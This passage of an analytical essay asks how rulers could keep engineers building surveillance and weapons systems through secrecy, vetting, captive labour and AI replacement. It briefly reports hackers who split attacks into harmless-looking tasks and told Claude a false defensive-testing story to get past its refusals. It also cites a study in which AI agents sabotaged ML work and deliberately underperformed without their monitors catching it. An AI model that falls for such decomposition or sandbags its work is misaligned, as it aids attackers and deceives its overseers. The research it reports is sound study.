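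Work on Dragonfly may have continued into early 2019. Employees noticed about 900 changes to its code between December 2018 and February 2019, according to TechSpot (2019), though Google denied that the project was still active. In July 2019, a Google vice president told a Senate hearing that the company had terminated the project (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Senator Hawley Grills Google Exec During Judiciary Committee Hearing*, 2019).

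Secrecy kept most of Google's staff from objecting for over a year, but it also gave the privacy team a second grievance, that executives had deceived it. The leak came early enough to matter, because Google had planned to launch between January and April 2019. One source said Beaumont would have liked most people to find out only on launch day, too late to influence the design.

### What secrecy costs

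Scientists on the Manhattan Project complained that compartmentalization slowed their work. The physicist Leo Szilard told Congress that the bomb could have been ready 18 months earlier without it. Edward Condon left Los Alamos after about a month, partly because the rules depressed him. The physicist James Franck accepted that secrecy had been necessary but said it had wasted talent and "precious time". Leslie Groves, who directed the project, believed that compartmentalization made people more efficient by keeping them on their own tasks. Nobody can test Szilard's figure, and both he and Groves felt strongly about the policy.

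The physicist Richard Feynman writes in *Los Alamos From Below* that workers at the Oak Ridge plant handled uranium dissolved in water without knowing it could start a dangerous chain reaction. The Army had calculated that the plant would never hold enough uranium for a bomb, but a reaction in water needs far less. Emilio Segrè, a Los Alamos physicist, discovered the danger only because he insisted on seeing the plant. Feynman then persuaded a colonel that the staff could not follow safety rules reliably unless they understood the reasons for them.

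Feynman also took over a group of young technicians who calculated the bomb's behaviour on IBM machines. They had solved three problems in nine months without knowing what the numbers meant. After Feynman got permission to tell them, they solved nine in three months, nine times as fast. Some of this improvement probably came from having a new supervisor and learning to run several problems at once. The technicians were also excited to be helping in the war. Engineers who discovered they were helping to track protesters might work more slowly.

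Secrecy can also make software hard to debug. If a police drone follows the wrong person, the fault may lie in the camera, the model or the watch list. An engineer with access to all three could test each in turn, but three teams forbidden to share their results could each conclude that their own part works, or spend weeks building the same test. Los Alamos was set up partly to solve this problem. According to its official history, quoted in *What is wrong with us?* (1983), early work on the bomb had suffered because the researchers were not in one place.

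### Do AI companies need to deceive their engineers?

Oak Ridge needed code names and a false story to hide its purpose because a uranium plant has few possible uses. The people who train a general-purpose AI model may not know what customers will do with it, even without such secrecy, because it has so many uses. An engineer who teaches a model to read blurred photographs could be helping doctors, mapmakers and the secret police at the same time.

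The engineers can still foresee how the model might be used. But to be sure they aren't helping the police, they would have to stop improving the model for everyone or obtain enforceable limits before delivery. Many engineers will be reluctant to give up useful work because of one customer whose plans they cannot see.

Engineers still have to connect the model to the cameras, load the watch list and check that the system finds the right people, so they will know what it is for. But there may be only 20 of them, working for a contractor that the ruler trusts, instead of several thousand at the AI company.

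A user can also compartmentalize a task to get around a model's trained refusals. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used its model Claude to attack about 30 organizations. The hackers divided the attacks into small tasks that looked harmless and told the model it was doing defensive tests for a security company. The workers at Oak Ridge were also given small tasks and a false explanation.

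### How rulers check loyalty

Even the most secret project needs some people who understand it, and the ruler will want them to be loyal. A background check examines a person's past, relatives and friends. The Manhattan Project ran especially thorough checks on scientists who had recently come from enemy-controlled countries. It also placed undercover agents in laboratories, and its surveillance teams posed as hotel clerks, painters and gamblers.

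But the project made exceptions to its rules for people it needed. Oppenheimer had supported communist causes, and one investigator suspected that he was still connected with the Communist Party. In July 1943, Groves ordered that he be cleared anyway because Oppenheimer was "absolutely essential to the project". In November 1946, with the war over, Groves wrote to the head of the new Atomic Energy Commission that he had cleared several people despite doubts about their loyalty, and that he now saw no reason why the commission could not remove them. Oppenheimer lost his clearance in 1954.

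The checks also failed to identify Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who was giving the bomb's secrets to the Soviet Union.

Informers are employees who secretly report on their colleagues. Suppose two of the hypothetical drone force's twelve maintainers are informers. If one of the other ten wants to organize a refusal and approaches four colleagues at random, there is a 62 percent chance that at least one of the four is an informer. Maintainers may keep quiet even if there are no informers, because they cannot be sure that there are none.

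This distrust can do lasting harm. Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch found in 2021 that East German counties with more secret police informers had lower trust and income long after reunification. Their study covered whole populations, so it does not show how informers affect an engineering team.

A polygraph records breathing, pulse and sweating while someone answers questions, on the theory that lying changes them. In a 2003 report, the US National Research Council considered a hypothetical workforce of 10,000 people with ten spies among them. If a fairly accurate polygraph were set to catch eight of the spies, it would also flag about 1,600 innocent people. Polygraphs are even less suited to predicting refusal, because an engineer who has never considered disobeying an order can truthfully deny any intention to do so.

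Party oversight gives political officials a say in how an organization is run and whom it promotes. In the Chinese military, for example, political commissars share authority with commanders. A purge removes many suspect people at once, often including some who have done nothing disloyal.

### When competence is a threat to the ruler

Rulers who choose subordinates for loyalty often end up with incompetent ones. *Dictators and their Viziers* (Egorov and Sonin, 2011) offers an explanation, using a model in which a dictator chooses a vizier, or chief adviser, whom plotters may try to recruit. A competent vizier is better at judging which plots will succeed, so a weak dictator may prefer a mediocre one.

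Suppose one plot in five would succeed with the vizier's help. The vizier gains 10 by joining a plot that succeeds and loses 10 by joining one that fails. A vizier who cannot tell which plots will succeed would lose 6 on average by joining (0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 10), and so stays loyal. If the vizier can always tell, they join every plot that will succeed. The dictator cannot prevent this with threats, because an overthrown dictator cannot punish anyone.

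A co-author called this a "toy model" in *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), meaning one that illustrates an idea but cannot be used for precise forecasts. It also fits engineers less well than viziers. Being good at training models does not help anyone judge a coup's chances, and a ruler usually survives an engineer's refusal and can punish it. Most rulers can therefore employ brilliant engineers without much fear of being overthrown by them.

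The trade-off between loyalty and competence applies more strongly to engineers who control a chokepoint. The best engineer on a drone system knows which fault would ground the fleet, how long the repair would take and when the ruler would most need the drones. A chief designer might also be able to build a secret loyalty into an AI model. Zakharov (2016), in *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates*, considers another reason for disloyalty, subordinates' opportunities elsewhere. An engineer with offers from foreign companies depends less on the ruler's favour than a mediocre colleague does.

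How much competence a ruler can sacrifice for loyalty depends on the enemy. A missile that misses its target is useless against another army, but a surveillance system that often identifies the wrong person may still frighten protesters. In a later model by Egorov and Sonin, repression reduces the threat to rulers but gives them more to lose if they fall, so they put even more weight on loyalty when choosing whom to employ.

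### Stalin's physicists

The Soviet atomic project suggests that even a very suspicious ruler may protect competent people while he needs them. In August 1945, Joseph Stalin put Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, in charge of the project. Beria's agents watched the physicists closely, and some of the work relied on prison labour.

Ideology also endangered the Soviet bomb project. In 1948 the government banned genetics as a false bourgeois science, and many biologists lost their jobs. Officials then planned a conference for March 1949 at which they could have condemned relativity and quantum mechanics in the same way. According to later recollections, Beria asked Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific leader, whether these theories were really anti-materialist. Kurchatov replied that giving them up would mean giving up the bomb. Stalin cancelled the conference and reportedly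 told Beria to leave the physicists in peace, adding, "We can always shoot them later." The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb that August.

A failed bomb test would have been obvious, whereas officials could blame a bad harvest on the weather or saboteurs. This may help explain why Stalin sacrificed competence in biology but not in nuclear physics.

Beria compartmentalized the work as well. Kurchatov and a few others saw the American secrets Fuchs had supplied, while colleagues repeated some of the calculations without knowing that the answers already existed. This duplication took extra time, but it let Beria check the intelligence.

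Fear kept some physicists at work without making them loyal. Lev Landau, who had spent a year in prison before the war, did important calculations for the bomb, but the secret police recorded him calling himself a "learned slave". The threat lasted only as long as the ruler did, as in Egorov and Sonin's model. After Stalin died in 1953, Landau stopped working on the bomb, reportedly saying that he was no longer afraid.

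### Treason trials and purges

Russia has been less protective of its experts on hypersonic flight, which is essential to some of its newest missiles. On 5 May 2026 a court in Novosibirsk sentenced Valery Zvegintsev and Vladislav Galkin to 12 and a half years each for treason, according to Kommersant. A closed appeal began on 29 October. Two of Zvegintsev's colleagues at the same institute, Anatoly Maslov and its director, Alexander Shiplyuk, had been sentenced to 14 and 15 years in 2024.

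Past service to the state does not prevent such trials. AFP's *Russia jails space engineer for 7 years for treason* (2016) reports that a court sentenced Vladimir Lapygin, who worked at a rocket institute, to seven years in prison in 2016, two years after he received a medal for contributions to Russia's economy and defence. The Moscow Times' *Moscow Judge Orders Detention of Space Researcher on Treason Allegations* (2026) reports another arrest in July.

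Prosecutors accused these scientists of treason, not of refusing to work, though the trials may still discourage dissent. They also discourage research. In a 2023 open letter, staff at Zvegintsev's institute wrote that they did not know how to keep doing their jobs, because ordinary publications and conference talks could lead to treason charges. They said the best students were refusing to join them and talented young employees were leaving science. Russia has continued to fire hypersonic missiles of existing designs at Ukraine. The loss of researchers would probably affect the next generation of missiles first, but no study has measured this effect.

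China's recent purges are better evidence of an effect on output. In 2023 the government removed the leaders of its Rocket Force, which controls its land-based nuclear missiles, and the defence minister, who had previously run weapons procurement. Three senior executives of state missile and arms companies lost their seats on a political advisory body that December. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute found that Chinese arms companies' revenue fell by 10 percent in 2024, while global arms revenue grew. It attributed the fall largely to corruption allegations, which led officials to postpone or cancel major contracts.

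Most of these removals were officially for corruption, and some of the charges may be true. In January 2024 Bloomberg reported US intelligence findings that corruption had left some Chinese missiles filled with water instead of fuel. If those findings are right, party oversight had promoted people who seemed loyal but hid serious failures from their superiors.

In Iran, vetting has mostly meant looking for spies. In August 2025 Iran executed Roozbeh Vadi, a nuclear specialist, for allegedly giving Israel information about a scientist whom Israel had killed in the war that June. Israel killed more than a dozen nuclear scientists in that war, which suggests earlier checks had missed its sources. Nobody can separate the effect of arrests on Iran's weapons work from that of the killings and bombing.

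A government can also lose an expert to a rival by being too suspicious. In 1950 the United States withdrew the security clearance of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist in California, because of alleged communist links. It kept him in the country for five years and then let him go to China, where he led that country's missile programme.

### How division and vetting change the numbers

Compartmentalization makes it harder for people to refuse together, but it can reduce the number of refusals needed to stop a force. Suppose the drone force splits its twelve maintainers into four groups of three. Each group learns only one job, never meets the others and needs two of its three members to keep working. The force still needs eight maintainers, but two refusals in the same group now stop it.

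| | One team of twelve | Four separate groups of three |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals that stop the force | Any 5 | 2 in the same group |
| Chance of stopping if each person refuses independently with probability 0.3 | 28% | 62% |
| Chance of stopping if refusal thresholds run from 0 to 11 | 100% | 18% |

Dividing the maintainers into groups more than doubles the risk to the ruler if they decide independently, but helps the ruler greatly if they follow each other's example. Suppose each maintainer refuses to work once a certain number of colleagues have refused, and these thresholds run from 0 to 11. In a single team, they refuse one after another until nobody is working. After the split, the first refuser stops the force only if the one colleague with a threshold of 1 is in the same group, a 2 in 11 chance.

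Vetting reduces the number of people willing to refuse, but a careless purge can itself leave the force with too few people to operate. The surveillance agency from the previous section has 100 engineers and needs 75, and 30 of them would refuse an order to track protesters. Suppose a test could identify dissenters as accurately as the National Research Council's hypothetical polygraph identifies spies. It would flag 24 of the 30 dissenters and about 11 of the 70 loyal engineers. If the ruler dismisses everyone flagged, 65 engineers remain, ten fewer than the agency needs to operate.

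If the ruler then hires 35 people who have passed the same test, and the applicants were as likely to be dissenters as the original staff, only about nine of the 100 engineers would refuse, while stopping the agency would take 26 refusals. A ruler who hires replacements before dismissing anyone can therefore make refusal much less likely, provided there are enough qualified applicants. Camera technicians are easier to replace in this way than the few people who can design a hypersonic missile.

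The ruler also becomes more dependent on the people who do the vetting. They know everyone's secrets and can remove rivals by calling them disloyal, so they resemble Egorov and Sonin's viziers much more than the engineers do. After Stalin died, his successors considered Beria so dangerous that they arrested him within four months and later had him shot.

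## Coerced and captive scientists and engineers

Vetting does not help a ruler when the only people who can do a job are disloyal. The ruler may then turn to captive labour, which is skilled work by people the state imprisons, confines or bars from leaving. Guards can force prisoners to show up for work, but may not be able to make them do difficult work well, such as designing an aircraft.

### Effort and care

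Fenoaltea (1984), in *Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective*, models when threats work. Some tasks, such as hauling ore, mainly need effort, and an overseer can easily see who has stopped. Others, such as tending vines, mainly need care, and a careless worker can ruin an expensive plant. Threats make people work harder but also make them anxious, which harms careful work, so masters used rewards for it. In colonial Potosí's silver mines, for example, unfree workers carried and ground the ore, while the skilled men who cut it from the seam were free.

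Dari-Mattiacci's *Slavery and Freedom* explains the same pattern by how well the master can tell whether a captive is making an effort. Suppose a prisoner who digs hard misses the daily quota 1 percent of the time, and one who slacks misses it 95 percent of the time. If guards punish every missed quota, slacking raises the chance of punishment by 94 percentage points, so the punishment has to be only slightly worse than the digging. Now suppose a careful programmer's work contains a serious fault 10 percent of the time, and a careless programmer's 30 percent. If guards punish every serious fault, carelessness raises the chance of punishment by only 20 points, so the punishment has to be five times as bad as the effort of being careful. The careful programmer will also be punished one time in ten. Punishments that harsh may leave the ruler without a programmer, so the ruler may do better to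 offer a reward.

Modern surveillance will make threats more effective if the ruler's problem is a lack of information, but it might make things worse if the problem is that frightened people think badly.

One advantage of coercion is that captives cannot quit, as *Slavery versus Labor* (Dari-Mattiacci and de Oliveira, 2021) points out. This matters most in complex jobs, where a replacement would need long training, so an employer may prefer captives for the most difficult work as well as the simplest.

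Here is roughly how the work behind an automated force fits on Fenoaltea's scale, from effort to care:

| Task | What a supervisor can see quickly | What careless or hostile work can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling training images | How many images the worker has labelled | A small share of wrong labels |
| Repairing drones | Whether the drone flies | A weak joint that breaks after 20 flights |
| Writing code | Whether the code passes its tests | A fault in conditions that nobody tested |
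| Training models | The model's test scores | Bad behaviour outside the tests; better methods the engineer never tried |
| Checking software | How many files the checker has read | Faults the checker noticed and did not report |

Checking software is especially hard to force, because when a checker finds nothing, a supervisor can't easily tell whether the checker is lazy or hostile or the software is good. The supervisor can plant known faults to see whether the checker reports them, but then needs someone trustworthy to plant them.

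Armies have long made parachute packers careful by having them jump with parachutes they packed themselves. This does not work for drone mechanics, because nobody flies in the drones they repair.

### Stalin's prison design bureaus

The Soviet Union put many of its best engineers to work in prison. In 1930 the aircraft designers Nikolai Polikarpov and Dmitry Grigorovich developed the I-5 fighter while under arrest, and the government released them the following year. The secret police built a larger system of prison bureaus, known as *sharashki*, in the late 1930s.

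Soviet police arrested Andrei Tupolev, the country's most famous aircraft designer, in October 1937. They later had him list other prisoners who could be useful, and accounts of the list's length range from 25 names to 200. According to HistoryNet, he led 150 specialists, who worked under guards who knew nothing about aviation. They had cigarettes and fairly good food and clothes, but did not know when or whether they would be released. Their Tu-2 bomber first flew in January 1941, and Tupolev was free by that summer. HistoryNet rates the Tu-2 as the best medium bomber of the war, which is generous, but the Soviet air force kept using it for years after the war.

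Sergei Korolev, a rocket designer, experienced both ends of Fenoaltea's scale. After his arrest in June 1938, interrogators beat a confession out of him, and a court sent him to dig in a gold mine in Kolyma, in the far north-east. Of the about 600 prisoners there when he arrived, reportedly only 200 were alive when he left a few months later. In 1940 he joined Tupolev's bureau, and in 1942, after repeated requests, the police moved him to a prison bureau in Kazan that developed rocket engines for aircraft. The government freed him and 34 other engineers in July 1944, citing their work on the engines. By September 1945 he was in Germany studying the V-2 missile, according to RussianSpaceWeb's *Sergei Korolev*. He later led the Soviet space programme.

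Captives did excellent engineering in these bureaus, but Tupolev and Korolev had done similar work when they were free, so the bureaus are not evidence that imprisoning engineers is a good way to get it. The police also shot the director of Korolev's institute and his deputy, whose solid-fuel rockets became the basis of a famous wartime weapon. War on the Rocks reports that the Soviet rocket programme stagnated while the German one advanced rapidly, and that the gold mine left Korolev with a heart condition that shortened his life.

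Soviet officials overlooked such losses because they thought forced labour cost almost nothing. The historian Asif Siddiqi found that this belief even led the police to arrest people whose skills they wanted, such as geologists for mining operations (cited in David-Fox 2016). A ruler who is short of engineers may thus arrest them as well as using those already in prison.

Hardly any of these engineers had refused to work for the state. The police had arrested them on invented charges, and many wanted to get back to their designs. Their success is therefore weak evidence of how well someone would work on a weapon they had refused to build.

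### The Germans on the island

The German rocket engineers who went to the Soviet Union in 1946 had no loyalty to the country. Soviet officers had little success recruiting Germany's leading rocket experts, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The Rest of the Rocket Scientists*. The Soviet government then decided to take the specialists it already had. Early on 22 October 1946, about 2,500 police officers and accompanying soldiers went to the homes of German specialists and told them to pack. RussianSpaceWeb's *German A-4 team in Moscow* counts 177 rocket specialists among those deported, 24 of them with doctorates.

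The Soviets paid the German specialists very well. Helmut Gröttrup, who led the largest group, officially earned 8,500 roubles a month, while Korolev earned 6,000 as a chief designer at the same institute. German engineers with a diploma earned 4,000, about four times as much as an average Russian engineer. Most families came too, and Gröttrup's had a six-room villa and a car with a driver.

Gröttrup still resisted. On the train, he wrote a protest against the deportation, which officials returned with a warning that they could send him to the Urals if he did not cooperate. In April 1947 he went on strike and offered to resign as leader of the Germans. He complained, among other things, that his Russian colleagues were uncooperative and that he was not told about the institute's other work. He returned to full-time work in July, apparently unpunished.

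The Germans helped assemble and launch V-2s in the autumn of 1947 and designed an improved missile, the G-1. Soviet reviewers praised the design in September, but the institute never built it. Officials did not trust the Germans with secrets, so used them mainly as consultants and teachers. By the start of 1949, almost all the Germans working for the armaments ministry were on Gorodomlya, an island in a lake north-west of Moscow.

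Sources disagree on how much the Soviets gained from the Germans. Przybilski (2002), in *The Germans and the Development of Rocket Engines in the USSR*, argues from Moscow archives and interviews with the Germans that even today's Soyuz rocket engines are based on their work. RussianSpaceWeb is more cautious. It notes that the main Russian account of one such engine gives the Germans no credit and that its dates do not match the period when they were most involved.

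Even if the Germans contributed a lot, they lost their leverage within a few years because the Soviet Union used them to train its own engineers. But Siddiqi (2008), in *Soviet rocket man was known in West*, writes that after the Germans were allowed to go home, interviews with them provided most of what the West knew about Soviet rocketry in the 1950s. A ruler who uses foreign captives has to hide the most important work from them, keep them for good or accept that they will reveal what they know.

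### Two Iraqi scientists

Iraq tried to force two of its leading nuclear scientists to work on a bomb, and only one did. In December 1979 security officers arrested Hussain al-Shahristani, a nuclear chemist, and tortured him for weeks. Jafar Dhia Jafar, a British-trained physicist, spoke up for him and was soon detained too.

Al-Shahristani says that Barzan al-Tikriti, Saddam Hussein's half-brother and head of intelligence, then asked him to help build a nuclear weapon. He refused. He spent about eleven years in prison, most of them in solitary confinement, and escaped during the 1991 Gulf War.

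Jafar spent about 20 months in detention. In June 1981, Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor. The Iraqi government released him that September, and he went on to lead its secret effort to enrich uranium. Fear, anger at the Israeli attack and the chance to lead his country's largest scientific project could all have persuaded him, but the evidence doesn't show how much each mattered.

Al-Shahristani's refusal deprived the programme of one expert but did not stop it, because Jafar could lead it without him. Thousands of people eventually worked for the programme, but it had not produced any weapons-grade uranium when war interrupted it in January 1991. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's history *Unclear Physics* (2016) attributes much of this slow progress to weak planning and oversight, so the delay is not good evidence of deliberate resistance.

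Mahdi Obeidi, who led a separate project to enrich uranium in centrifuges, describes in his memoir how much he feared Hussein Kamel, the son-in-law Saddam had put in charge. Kamel's threats could make Obeidi work long hours, but the project also needed knowledge that nobody in Iraq had. Obeidi's team got a test centrifuge working by 1990 with the help of German engineers whom Iraq had paid.

### Sabotage at Mittelbau-Dora

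Germany had used captives very differently, as laborers who assembled the V-2. Most were prisoners of the Mittelbau-Dora concentration camp, and they built nearly 6,000 of the missiles in tunnels near Nordhausen. About a third of the 60,000 people who passed through the camp died. Boris Chertok, a Soviet rocket engineer who inspected the site after the war, called Nordhausen a "City of Missiles and Death" in a chapter title of his memoirs.

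Fenoaltea's model fits the digging of the tunnels, where guards could see who was working and did not care how many died. Assembly required more careful work, which German civilians supervised and inspected. The SS treated some skilled prisoners a little better, since they were harder to replace.

Survivors described leaving screws loose, making weak welds and urinating on electrical parts. The SS hanged more than 200 prisoners for alleged sabotage. Nobody knows how many missiles failed because of sabotage. Many early V-2s broke up in the air, and engineers reduced the problem by strengthening the missile's shell, which suggests that the design was partly to blame. Some of the hanged prisoners may have made honest mistakes or no mistakes.

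The factory kept producing missiles despite the sabotage. Each prisoner did a small part of the job, inspectors could reject bad parts, and the SS had many more prisoners. A captive who designs a guidance system can do more damage than one who fits screws, and there may be nobody qualified to inspect the design.

### Which incentives worked

Fear kept people at work, but it does not explain why some of them worked well. Korolev had as much to fear in the gold mine, where his skills were useless, as in Tupolev's bureau. Fear failed completely with al-Shahristani. Fear can also distort results. *Medical Research in Stalin's Gulag*, whose abstract appears in a 2018 blog post, finds that imprisoned medical researchers had to produce work that pleased the camp administrators. An engineer in the same position might report that a drone's face matching works better than it does.

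Prison also frightened people who were still free. *In the shadow of the Gulag* (Miller and Smith, 2015) models the threat of imprisonment as a way for Stalin's government to discipline other workers while paying them less. A few prison bureaus might therefore make thousands of free engineers less likely to refuse work, even if the prisoners produced little.

The effect of threats to families is harder to judge. The Soviets let the wives of the German specialists choose to stay in Germany unless their husbands insisted, so they seem to have used families more to keep the engineers content than as hostages. North Korea, a better example of the threat, sends thousands of programmers abroad to take remote jobs under false identities, usually with minders and with relatives left at home. American officials said in 2022 that some earn more than $300,000 a year, most of which goes to the state.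 This shows that people under heavy coercion can write code good enough to sell. But their foreign clients can reject bad work, and the programmers are not building something that will be used against their own families.

The best-supported incentives are better conditions, the prospect of release and interest in the work. The Soviet government repeatedly freed engineers who had produced something it wanted. Mikhail Tsirulnikov, an artillery designer sentenced to eight years in 1939, was released early and became chief designer at the plant where he had been a prisoner, according to the Iofe Center. But these releases may have rewarded success without causing it, since prisoners could not count on the promise of release.

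Interest in the work is easier to see when people had some choice. Korolev asked to work on rocket engines while a prisoner, and stayed in rocketry for the rest of his life. Gröttrup had a high salary and a villa, but went on strike partly because he could not see what the rest of the institute was doing. Patriotism probably helped in the Soviet bureaus during the war, but the Germans' work shows that it was not essential.

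Skilled work can be forced. A ruler can offer an imprisoned engineer an interesting problem, decent food and a way out of prison, and many engineers will accept. The offer is less attractive to someone who was imprisoned for refusing to work on that problem.

### Who was left to describe it

These cases probably make captive labour look more productive than it was. Tupolev and Korolev became national heroes, so colleagues and historians wrote about their years in prison. One engineer's memoir of Tupolev's bureau, listed in an archive as *Tupolevskaia Sharaga* (1971), circulated illegally in the Soviet Union. Fewer people would have written about a bureau that produced nothing. Prisoners in the camps that served the Soviet atomic project left almost no accounts because so few witnesses survived, according to The Moscow Times' *The Slaves Who Built the Soviet Atomic Bomb*.

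The record is even less reliable on sabotage. Someone who secretly weakened a design had good reason to keep quiet, and the files would list only a faulty part. After the regime fell, that person had a reason to exaggerate, as did colleagues who had worked willingly and wanted to seem less guilty. The lack of proven sabotage in Tupolev's bureau is therefore weak evidence that there was none.

False accusations make the files even harder to use, because a government that calls every failure sabotage cannot tell from its own records how often sabotage happens. The police charged Korolev, for example, with destroying an experimental rocket plane that was standing undamaged in the institute's hangar.

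### Can a ruler now catch hidden resistance?

Software leaves a much better record than a welded joint. A code repository shows who wrote each line and when, and every change can be tested automatically and reviewed by another engineer before anyone uses it. Suppose these checks have an 80 percent chance of catching each planted fault, independently of the others. A captive who plants one fault has a one in five chance of going undetected, but one who plants five has a 99.97 percent chance of being caught at least once.

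Finding a fault does not prove that somebody put it there on purpose. If the ruler punishes every fault, the engineers will avoid difficult work and stick to methods they know, but if the ruler forgives honest mistakes, a saboteur can pass off deliberate faults as mistakes.

A patient saboteur can also get past good reviewers. In 2024 someone using the name Jia Tan added a backdoor to XZ Utils, a compression tool used in many Linux systems, after more than two years of helpful contributions. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered it because logins were taking about half a second longer than usual. Jia Tan, who was not a captive, had first earned the trust of the project's maintainer, which would be harder for a prisoner.

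AI could help a ruler most where he has no trustworthy reviewers. A captive reviewer may sympathize with the engineer who planted the fault, and a loyal police officer may not understand the code. An AI model belongs to neither group and can read every change. In *CTRL-ALT-DECEIT* (2025), Ward and colleagues had AI agents sabotage machine learning projects while other models monitored them. The monitors were good at detecting sabotaged code but worse at noticing when an agent deliberately performed below its ability. Human engineers who hold back present the same difficulty, since the code they submit may have no faults.

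Captive engineers can hide slow work more easily when nobody knows how long a task should take. On routine tasks, the ruler can compare a captive's work with that of other engineers or an AI system. That comparison is much less useful for a new guidance system that only three people in the country know how to design. If one of them thinks of a better design and never mentions it, a monitor has no file to examine.

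## AI that replaces the engineers and maintainers

An AI system that can check a captive engineer's code may also be able to write it, in which case the ruler would need neither the captive nor a free engineer who might refuse or emigrate. An automated force needs people to write and fix software, retrain models, run data centres, repair machines and make parts. AI has got much further with the first three jobs than with repairing machines and making parts.

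### Writing and fixing software

Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that its model Claude wrote over 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May, compared with a few percent before February 2025.

AI can write 90 percent of engineers' code without doing 90 percent of their work. According to a guess in a 2025 post from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, engineers whose AI wrote that much would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to generate code of little value.

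For a force already in use, fixing old software matters more than writing new software. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's systems by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. On the most open-ended coding tasks, Claude succeeded in 76 percent of sessions in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. However, another copy of Claude judged whether the sessions succeeded.

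OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives lower figures for its own agents, AI systems that carry out a task step by step without waiting for instructions. In October, the agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 percent.

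Suppose a software update for the drones consists of ten tasks, and an agent has a 46 percent chance of completing each one. With one try at each task, it would finish about one update in 2,400. With ten tries at each, it would finish 98 percent of them. The 98 percent figure is too optimistic, because an agent that fails once will often fail again for the same reason. But a ruler with good automatic tests can let agents try repeatedly and keep whatever passes, without asking an engineer to choose.

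### Retraining models

Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February, by a measure the company proposed in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The Chinese news outlet 凤凰网 explains in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that "leading" means doing most of a task from general instructions while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90 percent of the measured work but did none of it entirely alone. Anthropic built the measure from about 15,000 tasks in its July records and had Claude rate them.

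METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks before it published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did before October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR would not be surprised by a speedup closer to 1.3 or 3 times, and guesses that AI is responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check these conclusions.

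A ruler may need much less than this. To recognize a new kind of mask, police need only new pictures, an existing training method and a test score to aim for, and AI is strongest at this kind of work. In one of Anthropic's regular tests, an AI has to speed up code that trains a small AI model. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast on average.

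Claude can also do some research without being given the steps. Anthropic gave a group of agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23 percent of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97 percent, using about $18,000 of computing. But people chose the problem and the scoring method, and the agents' solution did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

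### Running data centres

OpenAI estimated that between August and mid-October its agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but 25 percent of the time at writing the code that runs models for users. For a police force that already has a model, running it matters more than training it, because the force's cameras may send it pictures all day.

Agents can also find faults in a system while it is running. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of Anthropic's training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the computers and little else. In about two hours, Claude found the setting responsible and confirmed a fix, work that would normally have taken a person two or three days.

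Ordinary automation already does much of the remaining work. Llama 3's training was interrupted hundreds of times during a 54-day stretch, but Meta's staff had to make a significant manual intervention only three times. Since 2018 an AI system has directly controlled the cooling in some of Google's data centres, with operators able to take over. A person still has to replace dead processors, but a ruler with spare computing capacity can leave them in place for months.

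### Repairing machines and making parts

In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced that a humanoid robot running its Gemini Robotics 2.5 models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 percent success. This was a proof of concept for a task that is the same for every box. Repair work varies more, because a mechanic has to work out why a drone pulls to the left, remove a stuck screw without cracking the frame, and notice that the part behind it is also worn.

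General-purpose models are less reliable at controlling robots. In November, the testing company Artificial Analysis had several of them control a simulated humanoid. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts across ten tasks. At that failure rate, a robot maintaining real drones would probably break more than it repaired.

Specialized robots have done a few maintenance jobs for years. A docking station made by the Israeli company Airobotics uses a robotic arm to swap drone batteries. The US Air Force has used robots with lasers to strip paint from F-16s. Rolls-Royce has developed a robot that grinds damaged blades smooth inside a jet engine, but a specialist guides it remotely. That robot moves the skilled job from the air base to the manufacturer, which may be in another country.

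A ruler could make robotic repair easier by ordering drones built from a few large modules. When a motor failed, a simple robot could replace the drone's whole arm, including the motor. The force would then throw away more working parts and depend more on the factory.

Factories are easier to automate than repair shops because they make the same thing repeatedly. The Japanese company Fanuc has reportedly run robot production lines unsupervised for up to 30 days at a time since 2001. But people have to set up such a line and modify it when the product's design changes, and the line needs motors, magnets and chips from suppliers who may refuse to sell.

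### Company figures assume willing staff

All the figures from Anthropic and OpenAI come from workplaces where people want the agents to succeed. Employees choose suitable tasks, give the agents access to the right computers and explain what they want. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, so its rising success rates do not measure ability alone. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) quotes the company as saying that "humans are still central to AI development".

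If a ruler's engineers walked out, AI agents would have to do all their work, including tasks the engineers had never considered delegating. The agents would lack any instructions that only the engineers knew, and an engineer might have changed the passwords or deleted the tests before leaving.

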